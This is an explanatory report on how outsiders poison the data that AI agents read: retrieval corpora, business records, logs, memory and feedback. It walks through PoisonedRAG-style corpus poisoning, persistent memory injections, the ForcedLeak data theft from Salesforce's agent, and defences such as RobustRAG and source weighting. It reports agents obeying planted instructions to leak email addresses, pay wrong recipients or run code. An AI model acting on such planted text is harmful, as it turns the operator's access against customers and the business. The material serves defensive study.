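# When Outsiders Can Write to an AI Agent's Data: Threat Models for Retrieval Corpora, Business Databases, Logs, Memory and Feedback

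## How outsiders come to write to an agent's data

Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as large language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". An agent calls a tool, such as a database query or an email program, and uses the result to choose its next step, repeating this until it finishes the task. Agents that answer customers or investigate faults read documents, customer records, logs and their own saved notes, and people outside the business can write to many of these.

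A *store* is a place that holds content for an agent to read later or for a training process to learn from. The *agent pipeline* consists of the language model, its stores, its tools and the processes that update them. An *external party* is anyone outside the operator's control whose text or signals reach that pipeline, such as a customer, the author of a website or an ordinary user. *Poisoning* means placing content in a store so that it changes later behaviour in the attacker's favour. It doesn't require a break-in, because many stores exist to take in what outsiders write.

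### One stream of text

At each step, the model can use stored data only if the software around it has put that data into the context window, the limited amount of text the model can process at once. According to Anthropic, the window usually contains the developer's system instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the message history and external data. Some of this arrives before the task begins, and some only when the agent fetches it. Long tasks overflow the window, so agents also write notes to storage outside it and load them later.

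Everything an agent reads reaches its model as a single sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre who signs with an initial, explains the consequence by comparing language models with databases. A database engine can receive a command and its values separately. When it does, nothing a visitor types into a form can become a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV containing hidden instructions to approve the candidate, the model may follow them.

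In an *indirect prompt injection* attack, instructions reach the model through content it was meant to read rather than from its user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for*, when most work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the user. They found that text on a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when a user had the page open, even if the user couldn't see the text.

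Developers usually mark who wrote each passage by putting tags around it, but the tags help less than one might expect. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) measures how models internally represent the speaker of a passage and finds that when the tag and the writing style conflict, the style has more influence than the tag. Text in a tool's output that reads like a user's request can therefore carry some of a user's authority. Training and marking methods can make the boundary between speakers firmer, though David C doubts that any of them will make it complete.

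### Direct and indirect write access

Northgate is a fictional firm that sells heating equipment. Its AI agents sort sales enquiries, answer support questions and look into website faults. They can query customer records and issue refunds. They read from five data stores, and outsiders can affect the contents of every one.

| Store at the invented Northgate | Who can write to it directly | Who can write to it indirectly | Who reads it |
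|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiry records, filled from a public web form | Anyone with a browser | Anyone whose emails or calls staff copy into a record | The sales agent, and staff who ask it for summaries |
| Help index: manuals plus a customer forum | Northgate's technical writers; any customer with a forum account | Anyone whose text a customer copies into the forum | The support agent, for customers and staff |
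| Server logs | No outsider | Anyone who sends the website a request | The operations agent |
| Memory shared by support staff | Support staff | Customers whose messages the agent turns into notes | The support agent, in every staff member's sessions |
| Thumbs-up ratings | Any user of the support chat | Anyone who persuades users to rate in a certain way | The process that retrains the support model |

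Someone has *direct write access* to a store if they can put content of their choice into it themselves. A stranger who fills in the enquiry form and a customer who posts in the forum both have it. The help index is a *retrieval corpus*, a collection of documents that software searches for passages to add to the model's input, so a forum post and an official manual can appear in the same context window. The ratings are a *feedback channel*, which is any route by which users' ratings or behaviour change a model or agent.

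*Indirect write access* is the ability to get someone or something else to put content into a store. For example, outsiders cannot open the invented firm's server logs, but a web server typically records the address each visitor requests, so a visitor can put text in the logs by including it in the address. When the store is the agent's memory, the agent itself often writes the content.

Microsoft (2026) documented a commercial version of this. Over 60 days, its researchers found 50 distinct prompts from 31 real businesses behind web buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking a button opened the visitor's own assistant with a pre-filled request to summarise the page and to remember the company as a trusted source, or something similar. The company could therefore try to influence the assistant's memory without having access to the memory store. Microsoft counted attempts,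 and reports that their effect varied between assistants and over time, with some previously reported behaviours no longer reproducible. The figures are good evidence that ordinary firms will try to gain this kind of influence, but weaker evidence that they succeed.

### Planted instructions and planted facts

A *planted instruction* is stored text that works when the agent obeys it as a command. For example, a post on the forum of Northgate, an invented company, might tell any assistant that reads it to approve refunds without checking the order. A *planted fact* contains no command and works when the agent believes it. A post might falsely state that Northgate now refunds a certain boiler for up to five years after purchase. An agent that believes the post will issue those refunds as part of its normal work.

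Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, planted a false claim by publishing an article on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. The article cited an invented contest and put him first. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. A Business Insider reporter then published a rival claim but failed to displace him. Germain guesses that this was because more pages mentioned his version, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false.

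Neither kind has worked consistently better in experiments. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, tried to get both kinds into the long-term memory of two agent programs. With OpenClaw, explicit commands to remember something got in 18% of the time and plausible false facts 8%. With HERMES, which saves material much more readily, commands got in 43% of the time and false facts 65%. What an agent's designers tell it to save seems to matter at least as much as the form of the text.

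False facts are harder for filters to catch than commands are. The best detector that Dash and colleagues tested, used as its makers supplied it, caught 84% of attacks with recognisable warning signs, such as explicit commands, and 43% of those without. A false refund policy, for example, may contain no commands for a filter to find, and someone has to know the real policy to recognise that it is false.

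### What changes when the attack is stored

An injection confined to one conversation ends when the conversation does, so *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) notes that the attacker must inject the text again for every interaction. Text stored in the agent's data doesn't have to be injected again. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to stored cross-site scripting, a web attack in which someone saves malicious code on a site, for example in a comment, and the site later delivers it to other people's browsers. The attacker can leave before anything happens, and need not know who will trigger the attack or what that person will ask.

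An agent often reads an outsider's text while working for someone else, who has more authority. A customer of the invented company Northgate might complain on Monday, the support agent might save a note about it, and on Thursday a manager might ask the same agent to clear a backlog of refunds. If the note contains a planted rule, the rule takes effect in the manager's session. A check of Thursday's conversation would find only the manager's honest request.

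A single write can also affect an agent many times, and how many depends on where the content is stored. *The Promptware Kill Chain* distinguishes content in documents or emails, which lies dormant until a search retrieves it, from content in an assistant's saved memory, which the software may load into every session whatever the topic.

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests this delay. In one example, an imported note tells the agent to name a different payment recipient in future expense summaries, and the agent saves this as a default rule. The researchers then delete the note, open a new session and ask for a routine summary, and the agent names the wrong recipient. Once agents had retained a rule planted in outside content, it redirected between 59% and 76% of later decisions across four combinations of agent and model. In 56% of cases on average, the agent adopted the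 attacker's choice, completed the legitimate task and showed no irregularity in how it worked. The first session included an explicit request to adopt a workflow convention, which makes saving a rule more natural than it might be elsewhere. That request does less to explain the later decisions, because the new task included neither the attacker's value nor an instruction to look up the rule.

Deleting the original does not delete what the agent derived from it. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, add that damage can build up from several slightly biased entries, none of which would trigger a safety filter on its own, and that agents sharing a store can pass the damage to one another.

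### The confused deputy

Text written by outsiders is dangerous mainly because the agent has more authority than the person who wrote it. Computer security called this the "confused deputy" problem long before language models. In 1988 the systems architect Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, told a "nearly true story" from a company that rented out time on shared computers.

Customers there could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to its system directory so that it could store usage statistics, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. One customer learnt the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, it overwrote the billing records, which the customer had no authority to do directly.

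Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and the operators, with no way to specify which to use for each job. Checking for forbidden file names would not have fixed this, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users had good reason to write there. He favoured *capabilities*, references that identify a file and carry the permission to use it. The compiler would write its statistics with the operators' capability and the debugging output only with one supplied by the customer.

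An agent is in much the same position as the compiler. A stranger cannot issue a refund at the invented Northgate, but the support agent can, and the stranger can write text that the agent reads. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three differences from Hardy's case. The agent's decisions depend on its prompt and are probabilistic. Authority passes through a chain of people, programs and services. The malicious request arrives as content in a document or email, whereas Hardy's customer had to supply a file name openly. In the paper's worked example, a user asks an agent to summarise invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent but does not pass on the restriction that the job is read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can verify who is calling, but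 it cannot determine that an outsider's email started the chain.

David C thinks the comparison holds, with the important exception that designers can repair a classical confused deputy but not a language model, which is "inherently confusable". On this view, it makes sense to limit what a confused agent could do, so a threat model should list the tools an agent can call as well as the people who can write to its data.

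### Three stages of success

For a stored attack to succeed, the content must enter the store, a later task must bring it into the context window, and the agent must then act on it as the attacker hoped. In symbols:

P(success) = P(write) × P(retrieve given write) × P(act given retrieve)

Each factor assumes that the stage before it has already happened, so the multiplication does not require the stages to be independent.

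Suppose, with invented numbers, that a false refund rule has a 90% chance of getting past the forum moderators at the fictional Northgate. If it does, each refund question has a 20% chance of bringing it into the agent's context, and the agent, having read it, has a 30% chance of paying a wrongful refund. For one question, the probability of a wrongful refund is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054, or a little over 5%. If the post stays up while customers ask 50 such questions, and the outcome of each is independent of the others, the probability of at least one wrongful refund is 0.9 × (1 − 0.94^50), or about 86%.

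Attackers can also try more than once. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) gives the chance of at least one poisoned write in N attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For any fixed p above zero, this approaches 1 as N grows. The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that no poisoned writes are detected or deleted, but a real operator may well notice repeated copies of the same post. It is therefore more useful as a warning against relying on a small p than as a forecast.

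Xie and colleagues measured all three stages, using five models on shopping, travel and finance tasks. On average, 77% of attempts reached the store, 86% of those returned to the context in a later session, and 65% of those produced the attacker's result. End to end, 42% succeeded. The weak points differed widely between models. On the shopping tasks, GLM-5.1 stored only 37% of attempts but acted on every one that returned, whereas Llama-3.1-8B stored 96% and acted on 40% of those that returned. The overall attack success rates were fairly close, at 35% and 28%, but the GLM-5.1 system needs protection after the write, while the Llama-3.1-8B system would gain most from stricter checks before it.

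Published attack success rates are also hard to compare because researchers measure success at different stages. An *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. Dash and colleagues count an attempt as successful once the content is in memory. Wang and colleagues measure how often the agent later follows a rule it has already kept. Only the end-to-end figure from Xie and colleagues estimates how often an attack succeeds at every stage.

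Even the last factor, P(act given retrieve), depends on the agent's task. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) tested 29 commercially hosted models and found that storing a malicious instruction and carrying it out are separate events. Three models never emailed the attacker in 40 runs each when the later task asked only for a draft. When a follow-up task asked them to send the message, the same three did so in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs. Testing only the draft task would have put their P(act given retrieve) at zero.

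## Retrieval corpora: documents planted to be found and believed

The support agent at Northgate, the fictional heating firm, will read a customer's forum post only if a search selects it from thousands of other passages in the help index. Answering questions using passages found by a search is called *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG.

### How the search chooses what the model reads

Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into passages, often a few hundred words long. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, used passages of 512 or 768 tokens, with a small overlap in case a relevant statement crossed a boundary. An *embedding model* then converts each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passages about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions.

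When a question arrives, the software converts it into a vector too and compares it with the stored ones. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

sim(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

Here q and p are the vectors for the question and the passage. The score is 1 when they point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. The software ranks the passages by this score and copies the top k, often five, into the context window with the question. Other systems rank by shared words, typically with the BM25 formula, and some combine the two methods. Agents often search their own saved notes the same way.

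A high retrieval score indicates that a passage is about the question, but not whether it is true or who wrote it.

### The attacker's two conditions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, wrote the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker picks a target question Q and a wrong answer R, then looks for a set of passages Γ to add to the corpus D so that

model(Q, top-k(Q, D ∪ Γ)) = R

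The attack therefore has to meet two conditions. The planted passage must score among the top k, because the model never sees the rest. Zou and colleagues call this the retrieval condition. The model must also answer R after reading all k passages, which they call the generation condition. For a document search, these are the last two factors in the three-stage formula, P(retrieve given write) and P(act given retrieve).

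Suppose a customer of the fictional Northgate asks how long after purchase they can return a certain boiler for a refund. The true answer is 60 days. In this example, k = 3 and the similarity scores are invented.

| Passage in the help index | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|
| Official refund policy: 60 days | 0.82 |
| Honest customer's post quoting the 60-day policy | 0.77 |
| Warranty terms, with nothing about refunds | 0.71 |
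| Planted post, first draft: five years | 0.66 |
| Installation guide | 0.58 |

The planted post ranks fourth, so the agent reads three honest passages and answers 60 days. To reach the top three, the post has to score higher than the warranty terms, which score 0.71. The attacker rewords it to follow the question more closely, and its new score of 0.85 pushes the warranty terms out. The agent now reads the planted post, which gives five years, and two passages that give 60 days. It may still answer correctly. If the attacker adds two more posts that score 0.84 and 0.83, the planted posts take all three places, and the agent no longer reads the official policy, which scores 0.82 and contradicts them.

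Simpler attacks by Zou and colleagues show why both conditions matter. On Natural Questions, a public set of questions with a corpus drawn from Wikipedia, planted passages that merely repeated the question filled the search results but produced the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. False paragraphs with no text added to help the search find them made up about half of the retrieved passages and succeeded 69% of the time. On HotpotQA, another public set, paragraphs of the same kind succeeded every time. Someone who writes a plausible false paragraph on the right topic may therefore need no special technique.

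### From five planted passages to one

In the full PoisonedRAG attack, each planted passage combines text that helps the search find it with a short false account meant to make the model give the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues planted five such passages per target question in corpora of 2.7 million texts (Natural Questions), 5.2 million (HotpotQA) and 8.8 million (MS-MARCO, built from web documents). They counted an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appeared in the model's reply. With Google's PaLM 2 writing the answers, the success rates were 97%, 99% and 91% respectively, although the attacker could neither read the corpus nor query the search model.

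However, the system also retrieved five passages per question, and on Natural Questions about 96% of what the model read was planted. The 97% therefore largely measures whether a model believes a context made up almost entirely of planted text. Retrieving more genuine text weakened the attack, but it still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions when the system retrieved 50 passages and only about a tenth were planted. Against an agent that could search repeatedly before answering, the attack succeeded on 72%, 58% and 52% of questions in the three sets.

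The attack was also hard to notice by spot-checking ordinary questions. When Zou and colleagues put 1,000 unrelated questions to the poisoned system, it retrieved the planted passages for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed.

Later figures for the same attack are lower. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 attacks and 7 defences under common settings. With GPT-4o-mini writing the answers, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of Natural Questions targets and 81% on each of the other two datasets. They attribute the drop to the change of model from PaLM 2, which is no longer available. A planted instruction to give a particular answer was more successful than PoisonedRAG's planted facts on Natural Questions, at 94%, whereas in the original PoisonedRAG experiments a similar instruction reached 62%, well behind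 the planted facts.

Planting five passages in a corpus may be harder than planting one, and later attacks need fewer. CorruptRAG plants a single passage per question and tries to make it persuasive enough to outweigh a larger number of correct passages. In a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, two versions of the attack succeeded on 89% and 88% of Natural Questions targets. Those figures do not test the single-passage claim, because the benchmark must have planted about five passages per question for CorruptRAG as well. Its retrieval scores at k = 5 are close to perfect, which is arithmetically possible only with about that many. Better evidence of CorruptRAG's persuasiveness is that it held up better than rival attacks in corpora with many correct passages. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) describes another single-document attack, which also works on questions whose answer depends on several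 linked facts.

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, a 2026 paper by Chang, Bao and colleagues, concentrated on the retrieval condition. Earlier studies of indirect prompt injection had often placed the malicious text directly in the model's context. Chang and colleagues planted an instruction in 11 standard search collections and found that ordinary questions never brought it into the top five results. The contrast with Zou's false paragraphs makes sense, because a false statement about refunds resembles questions about refunds, while a general-purpose command resembles no particular question.

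They then added a short string of words, chosen by an automated search that repeatedly queried the embedding model and kept whatever raised the similarity score. With one planted item per question, adding ten or fewer tokens put that item in the top five almost every time on most of the collections. MS-MARCO and ArguAna, a collection of arguments, were harder, but the success rate typically passed 80% with about 15 tokens. On one financial collection, the success rate was between 90% and 100% with each of eight embedding models, including commercial ones from OpenAI and Voyage AI. The cheapest commercial runs cost $0.21 per target question, so an attacker could cover 50 likely questions for about $10.

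These are retrieval rates, and the agents' behavior after retrieval varied widely. In tests on an archive of real company emails, GPT-4o gave the attacker's chosen answer in only 2% to 16% of trials, although the planted email reached its context every time. It sent a phishing link to the user's whole contact list in 92% to 98% of trials. A single agent ran the attacker's code in 2% to 4% of trials, but a team of agents did so in 72% to 80%. Chang and colleagues suggest this is because the agent running the code received it from a trusted teammate and never saw the original email. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may well act on planted emails at different rates.

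The attacker also needs a good guess at which embedding model the target uses. A string built on one of Alibaba's small Qwen models got the item retrieved by OpenAI's model only 10% of the time, but strings built on OpenAI's model worked on other models 74% of the time on average. Chang and colleagues did not test systems that combine embeddings with word matching, or that re-sort the results with a second model.

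### When poisoning fails

The size of a corpus offers little protection. Chang and colleagues found no relation between the number of documents and the attack's success, and collections of over five million were as easy to poison as one of 36,000. Success depended on how closely the legitimate passages already matched the question. They measured this by the similarity score of the fifth-ranked legitimate passage, which a planted passage must exceed to be included when the system retrieves five passages. This score averaged about 0.64 on a medical collection where the attack never failed. On MS-MARCO, it averaged 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 for those where it failed.

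Adding correct documents to the corpus also helps at the generation stage. Zhang and colleagues built larger versions of each corpus by adding passages that stated the correct answers. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11% with a medium addition and 3% with a large one. The stronger version of CorruptRAG fell from 88% to 50% and then 20%, though it still reached 44% on the large version of MS-MARCO. The invented company Northgate could therefore state its refund policy clearly in several official documents. This takes little effort and also helps honest users, but it works only for questions the company has thought to answer.

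Pereira and colleagues tested 432 combinations of seven design choices and estimated the average effect of each choice. The questions came from HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. An attack succeeded if the planted text produced the manipulated answer.

| Change | Average effect on attack success |
|---|---|
| Graph-based search, which follows links between documents, instead of BM25 | −14 percentage points |
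| Embedding search instead of BM25 | −7 |
| gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout as the answering model | +17 |
| Adding a second copy of the corpus | −4 |
| Poisoning both copies instead of one | +6 |

The size and overlap of the passages made little difference. The model that resisted the attack better also declined to answer more often, so some of its resistance came from caution. The advantage over BM25 needs careful interpretation because the planted passages began with the question itself and repeated its key terms, which is close to ideal for a method that counts shared words. Strings tuned to an embedding model, like those Chang and colleagues used, would be a much harder test for embedding search. The benefit also depended heavily on the question set and was greater on MS-MARCO than on HotpotQA.

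Pereira and colleagues found that raising the number of retrieved passages, k, from 2 to 5 increased the chance of a planted passage in the results by 9 percentage points. Zou and colleagues had found that the attack weakened as k rose above the number of planted passages. These findings can both be true because a larger k first gives planted text more chances to be retrieved and then, once all of it has been retrieved, adds other text around it. How much the added text weakens the attack depends on what it contains. Zhang and colleagues found that on the original Natural Questions corpus, where most questions had only one correct passage in the top five, raising k brought in mostly irrelevant text and left the attacks about as effective as before.

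### Filtering odd or repeated passages

Some defences remove suspicious passages before the model reads them. *Perplexity* measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and garbled text scores high. Zou and colleagues found that filtering by perplexity could not remove planted passages without also discarding a large share of the honest ones, because GPT-4 had written the false accounts in fluent prose. The optimised strings from Chang and colleagues looked unusual at first, but repeating the malicious text brought its perplexity below that of normal documents. Deleting exact duplicates had no effect on PoisonedRAG because its passages all differ in wording.

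A related defense is to reword the user's question before the search, since the attacker prepared for a particular phrasing. This lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 97% to 87%. Against Chang and colleagues' method, it cut retrieval of planted documents by less than 10% on most collections, and an attacker who prepared for several phrasings recovered the loss.

Newer filters look for relationships between passages. *GuardRAG* (2026) groups retrieved passages by meaning and prunes groups that look coordinated, without extra calls to a language model. It works less well when only a few planted passages are retrieved, because they don't form a visible group, and it can discard legitimate passages that closely agree. At the fictional Northgate, a single false post would form no group, and the filter might prune five official pages as coordinated because they all repeat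 the refund policy, even though that repetition protects against poisoning.

In *TRIS*, Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) combined three checks: grouping passages with a second embedding model, looking for the structure of an attack, and asking a language model whether the evidence is consistent. They tested the combination against an attacker who knew the design and reworded the planted text to evade the structural check. Turning on the consistency check cut the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 32% to 15% and raised accuracy on clean data by 18 points. It also added 16 to 19 seconds per question, a long wait in a support chat.

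*RAGSentinel* (2026) makes a more general objection to defences that examine only the surface of the text. The attacker wrote that text and can therefore try to change any feature the defence looks for.

### Answering from each passage separately

In ordinary RAG, one planted passage can affect how the model reads all the others. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, avoid this with RobustRAG, which separates the passages into groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers. A planted passage can then corrupt only its own group's answer.

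RobustRAG combines the answers by keyword, because "60 days" and "within two months" would count as different votes if whole answers were compared. It extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, discards the rare ones, and asks the model to write a final answer from the rest. For longer replies, another version adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word when given each group separately. Both versions limit the influence of any single corrupted answer.

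That limit makes a guarantee possible. In the simplest case, each retrieved passage counts as one vote for an answer from a fixed list. If the attacker can insert m passages, they displace at most the m lowest-ranked honest passages of the k retrieved, so the top k − m honest passages remain. If the leading answer among those is ahead of the next by more than m votes, the planted passages can't change the result, whatever they contain, because they can add at most m votes to a rival.

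In the refund example, k = 3. With m = 1, the two remaining honest passages provide two votes for 60 days. The lead of 2 is greater than 1, so the answer is safe whatever the planted post contains. With m = 2, only the official policy remains, and there are two votes for five years against its one. The second planted post changes the result from 2–1 to 1–2 because it replaces a true vote with a false one.

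No counting rule can solve this when the text is the only evidence. If two of five retrieved passages give 60 days and three give five years, either group could be the planted one, and the passages could read exactly the same in both cases. A rule that chooses correctly in one case must therefore choose wrongly in the other. For this reason, Xiang and colleagues regard the problem as solvable only when useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones, and note that otherwise a person reading the passages could not solve it either. Irrelevant honest passages, such as the warranty terms, don't count towards the majority.

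On a set of current-affairs questions, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. It could guarantee a correct answer for 38% of the questions, whatever the attacker wrote. The main tests assumed one planted passage among ten, which is reasonable for web search but optimistic for a forum where one person can open many accounts. RobustRAG reduced the success rate of actual PoisonedRAG and prompt injection attacks from over 90% to about 10%.

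Isolation requires running the model once for each group, and the model cannot answer a question that needs facts from two passages if it sees them separately. Larger groups reduce both problems but leave fewer votes, and a single group containing every passage is the same as ordinary RAG.

Zhang and colleagues tested RobustRAG and other defences on Natural Questions. The table gives attack success rates, the share of target questions for which the system gave the attacker's answer.

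| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 62% | 60% | 31% | 5% |
| CorruptRAG, stronger version | 88% | 89% | 26% | 4% |
| Planted instruction | 94% | 94% | 28% | 3% |

Planted passages filled most of the top five in these tests, so RobustRAG's guarantee did not apply, yet it still cut the number of successful attacks by half or more. Zhang and colleagues conclude from their wider results that defences combining filtering with changes to how the system uses the passages only partly mitigate poisoning, although one of them, TrustRAG, looks close to a solution in these tests. TrustRAG gave correct answers to about 70% of the questions even though almost everything retrieved was planted, so many of those answers probably came from what the model already knew. The questions came from Natural Questions, which covers public facts. A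 model cannot have learned a private company's refund period in training, so its existing knowledge would be much less help to the same defence there.

Evaluations also need to measure accuracy, because a system that refuses every question has an attack success rate of zero. *PRA-RAG* (2026), another method for combining passages with a provable bound on the attacker's influence, minimises attack success subject to a minimum accuracy. In the benchmark, one attack failed completely on an undefended system, which answered 99% of questions correctly. With TrustRAG on, accuracy under the same attack was 82%.

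### Weighting passages by source

Honest passages can prevail over a larger number of planted ones if the system has information about the passages besides their text. At the invented Northgate, the obvious information to use is who wrote them. That requires a provenance label, a record of where each stored item came from.

*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each passage's similarity score by a reliability weight for its type of source. In its health example, government documents get a weight of 0.90 and user-generated content gets 0.40. The researchers set these weights by judgement rather than learning them from data, and they do not claim the weights are optimal.

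If those two weights are applied to the refund example and Northgate's own pages are treated like government documents, the official policy scores 0.82 × 0.90 = 0.74 and the best planted post scores 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.34. All the planted posts fall out of the top three, but so does the honest customer's post. The installation guide, which has nothing to do with refunds, enters the top three with a score of 0.52. At these weights, any official page with a similarity above 0.38 beats the best forum post. That is sensible for refund rules but a poor choice for questions about a strange noise in a boiler, where customers may know more than the manual.

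An attacker could also exploit the order of operations. The system first selects 3k passages by similarity alone, then applies the weights only to those. With k = 3, an attacker with nine posts that all score above 0.82 could fill the selection, excluding the official policy before its weight is applied. Searching official documents separately and always including the best matches would prevent this.

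*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) also uses weights, but applies them to votes. It produces one answer per source and gives more reliable sources a larger vote, which beats simple majority voting when the reliability estimates are good. Ten posts from one source therefore get no more votes than one post. The protection depends on what counts as a source. If each forum account is a separate source, an attacker can get more votes by opening more accounts. Treating the whole forum as one source prevents this, but a single campaign of planted posts can still decide the forum's one vote. Generating an answer for every source also takes a lot of computation when there are many.

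Researchers disagree about which signals deserve this trust. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) treats a document's search engine rank as a sign of reliability, and proves robustness under assumptions about the attacker. Xiang and colleagues avoid relying on rank or timestamps because attackers can manipulate both. When a web search engine weighs many signals, rank may be useful evidence of a site's standing. But in a help index that ranks by similarity alone, the planted post came first because its author wrote it to match the question. Giving extra weight to rank there would help the attacker.

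## Business databases: records filled in by customers and strangers

When a salesperson at the invented firm Northgate asks about a new enquiry, the agent fetches that specific record, whereas a forum post has to outscore thousands of other passages before an agent reads it. In the three-stage formula, P(retrieve given write) is therefore close to 1 for any record that staff routinely process, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about embedding models.

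### From a web form to an employee's agent

Companies keep details of customers and prospects in a customer relationship management system, or CRM. Salesforce, a large CRM vendor, offers Web-to-Lead, which creates a public form for a company's website. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* gives conference attendees and the targets of marketing campaigns as examples of people who fill it in. Whatever they type enters the CRM as a *lead*, the record of a possible customer. Support tickets and order notes reach databases in much the same way, as do a caller's words when an employee types them up.

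Suppose a stranger fills in the form at the fictional Northgate. The website saves the name, email address and message as a row in a database. A few days later, a salesperson asks the agent to summarise the lead. The agent calls a query tool, which returns the row as text, and the software adds that text to the context window. The row may also contain a colleague's notes and a status set by a manager, which reach the model in the same text as the stranger's message.

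The query tool often runs with the salesperson's permissions, which makes the agent a confused deputy, because the stranger who wrote the lead can use its text to misdirect the agent's access. Giving an agent the same permissions as the employee is less cautious than it sounds, because they cover everything the job might require in a year, and summarising one lead requires only one row.

### How far the comparison with cross-site scripting holds

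Dataconomy (2025) describes ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's agents, as the AI era's equivalent of cross-site scripting. Xie and colleagues drew the same comparison for stored injections in general. If a site inserts a visitor's comment into its pages unaltered, later readers' browsers run any script in it as the site's own code. The script can then do much of what the reader could do on that site, such as changing account details. Instructions planted in a sales lead likewise take effect with the authority of the employee who asks the agent about that lead.

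The repair for scripts injected into web pages doesn't work for instructions written in English. HTML, the language of web pages, marks scripts with particular characters. A site can replace those characters with codes that display the same symbols, and the browser then shows the script as text instead of running it. English has no such characters, so if a record contains a sentence asking for every customer's email address, software can't replace characters in it to stop a model from reading it as a request.

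Enquiries also differ from comments in that they are supposed to contain requests, whereas comments don't need to contain scripts. A customer who asks for a quote by Friday wants the agent to act on the message. A sales agent that could not act on anything in a record would be useless, so its designers have to decide which requests from strangers it may act on.

A script also does the same thing each time under the same conditions, while a model may follow a planted instruction once and ignore it the next time. Browsers largely confine a script to the site that delivered it, but an agent's tools may reach the CRM, email and chat. A false statement in a comment may also mislead an agent, though it has no effect on a browser.

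One web defence that does carry over is the *content security policy*, in which a site sends the browser a list of the servers from which its pages may load images and other material. The policy limits the damage after malicious text has got through.

### ForcedLeak: a five-dollar domain

Noma Security, a company that protects AI agents, reported the ForcedLeak vulnerability to Salesforce on 28 July 2025 and published it on 25 September. It affected organisations that used both Web-to-Lead and Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents. Noma rated ForcedLeak's severity 9.4 out of 10.

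*ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025), a repost of Noma's report, describes how the researchers built the attack. They first asked the agent a question about mixing colours. It answered, which suggested that it would take on work unrelated to sales. They then looked for a form field with enough room for instructions. The name, company and email fields allowed only 40 or 80 characters, which Noma considered too few, but the description field allowed 42,000.

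In the demonstration, an employee asked Agentforce to check the lead, answer the questions in it and draft an email with the results. One question asked for the email addresses of other leads. Another item asked for a preview image whose web address would include that answer. The agent looked up the email addresses and produced an image link containing them. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent the email addresses to Noma's server.

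Salesforce's content security policy should have blocked the request, but its list of allowed domains still included one whose registration had expired. Noma had bought that domain for $5, so the browser followed the policy and sent the data there.

Noma's argument that the leak would have been impossible without this bypass holds for the image route, but agents can have other ways to send data. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a demonstration in which an agent read an attacker's email, fetched Salesforce records and emailed them back, without an image or human involvement.

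The employee's request in Noma's test made the attack easier because it told the agent to answer the lead's questions. A salesperson might well write such a request, but a plain request for a summary could have had a different result. Noma showed that the leak was possible but did not measure how often the attack would succeed.

Salesforce regained control of the expired domain. On 8 September 2025, it also began enforcing Trusted URLs, a list of web addresses that agents' output may use, according to *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* (Paganini, 2025). Salesforce declined to say whether anyone had exploited the flaw, according to a Register article that updategamers (2025) copied. A spokesperson told SecurityWeek that prompt injection "remains a complex and evolving area".

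### SalesBleed: the same form a year later

In April 2026, Capsule Security found another way to leak corporate data from Salesforce's Agentforce through public forms, and a similar flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) reports that both companies issued patches.

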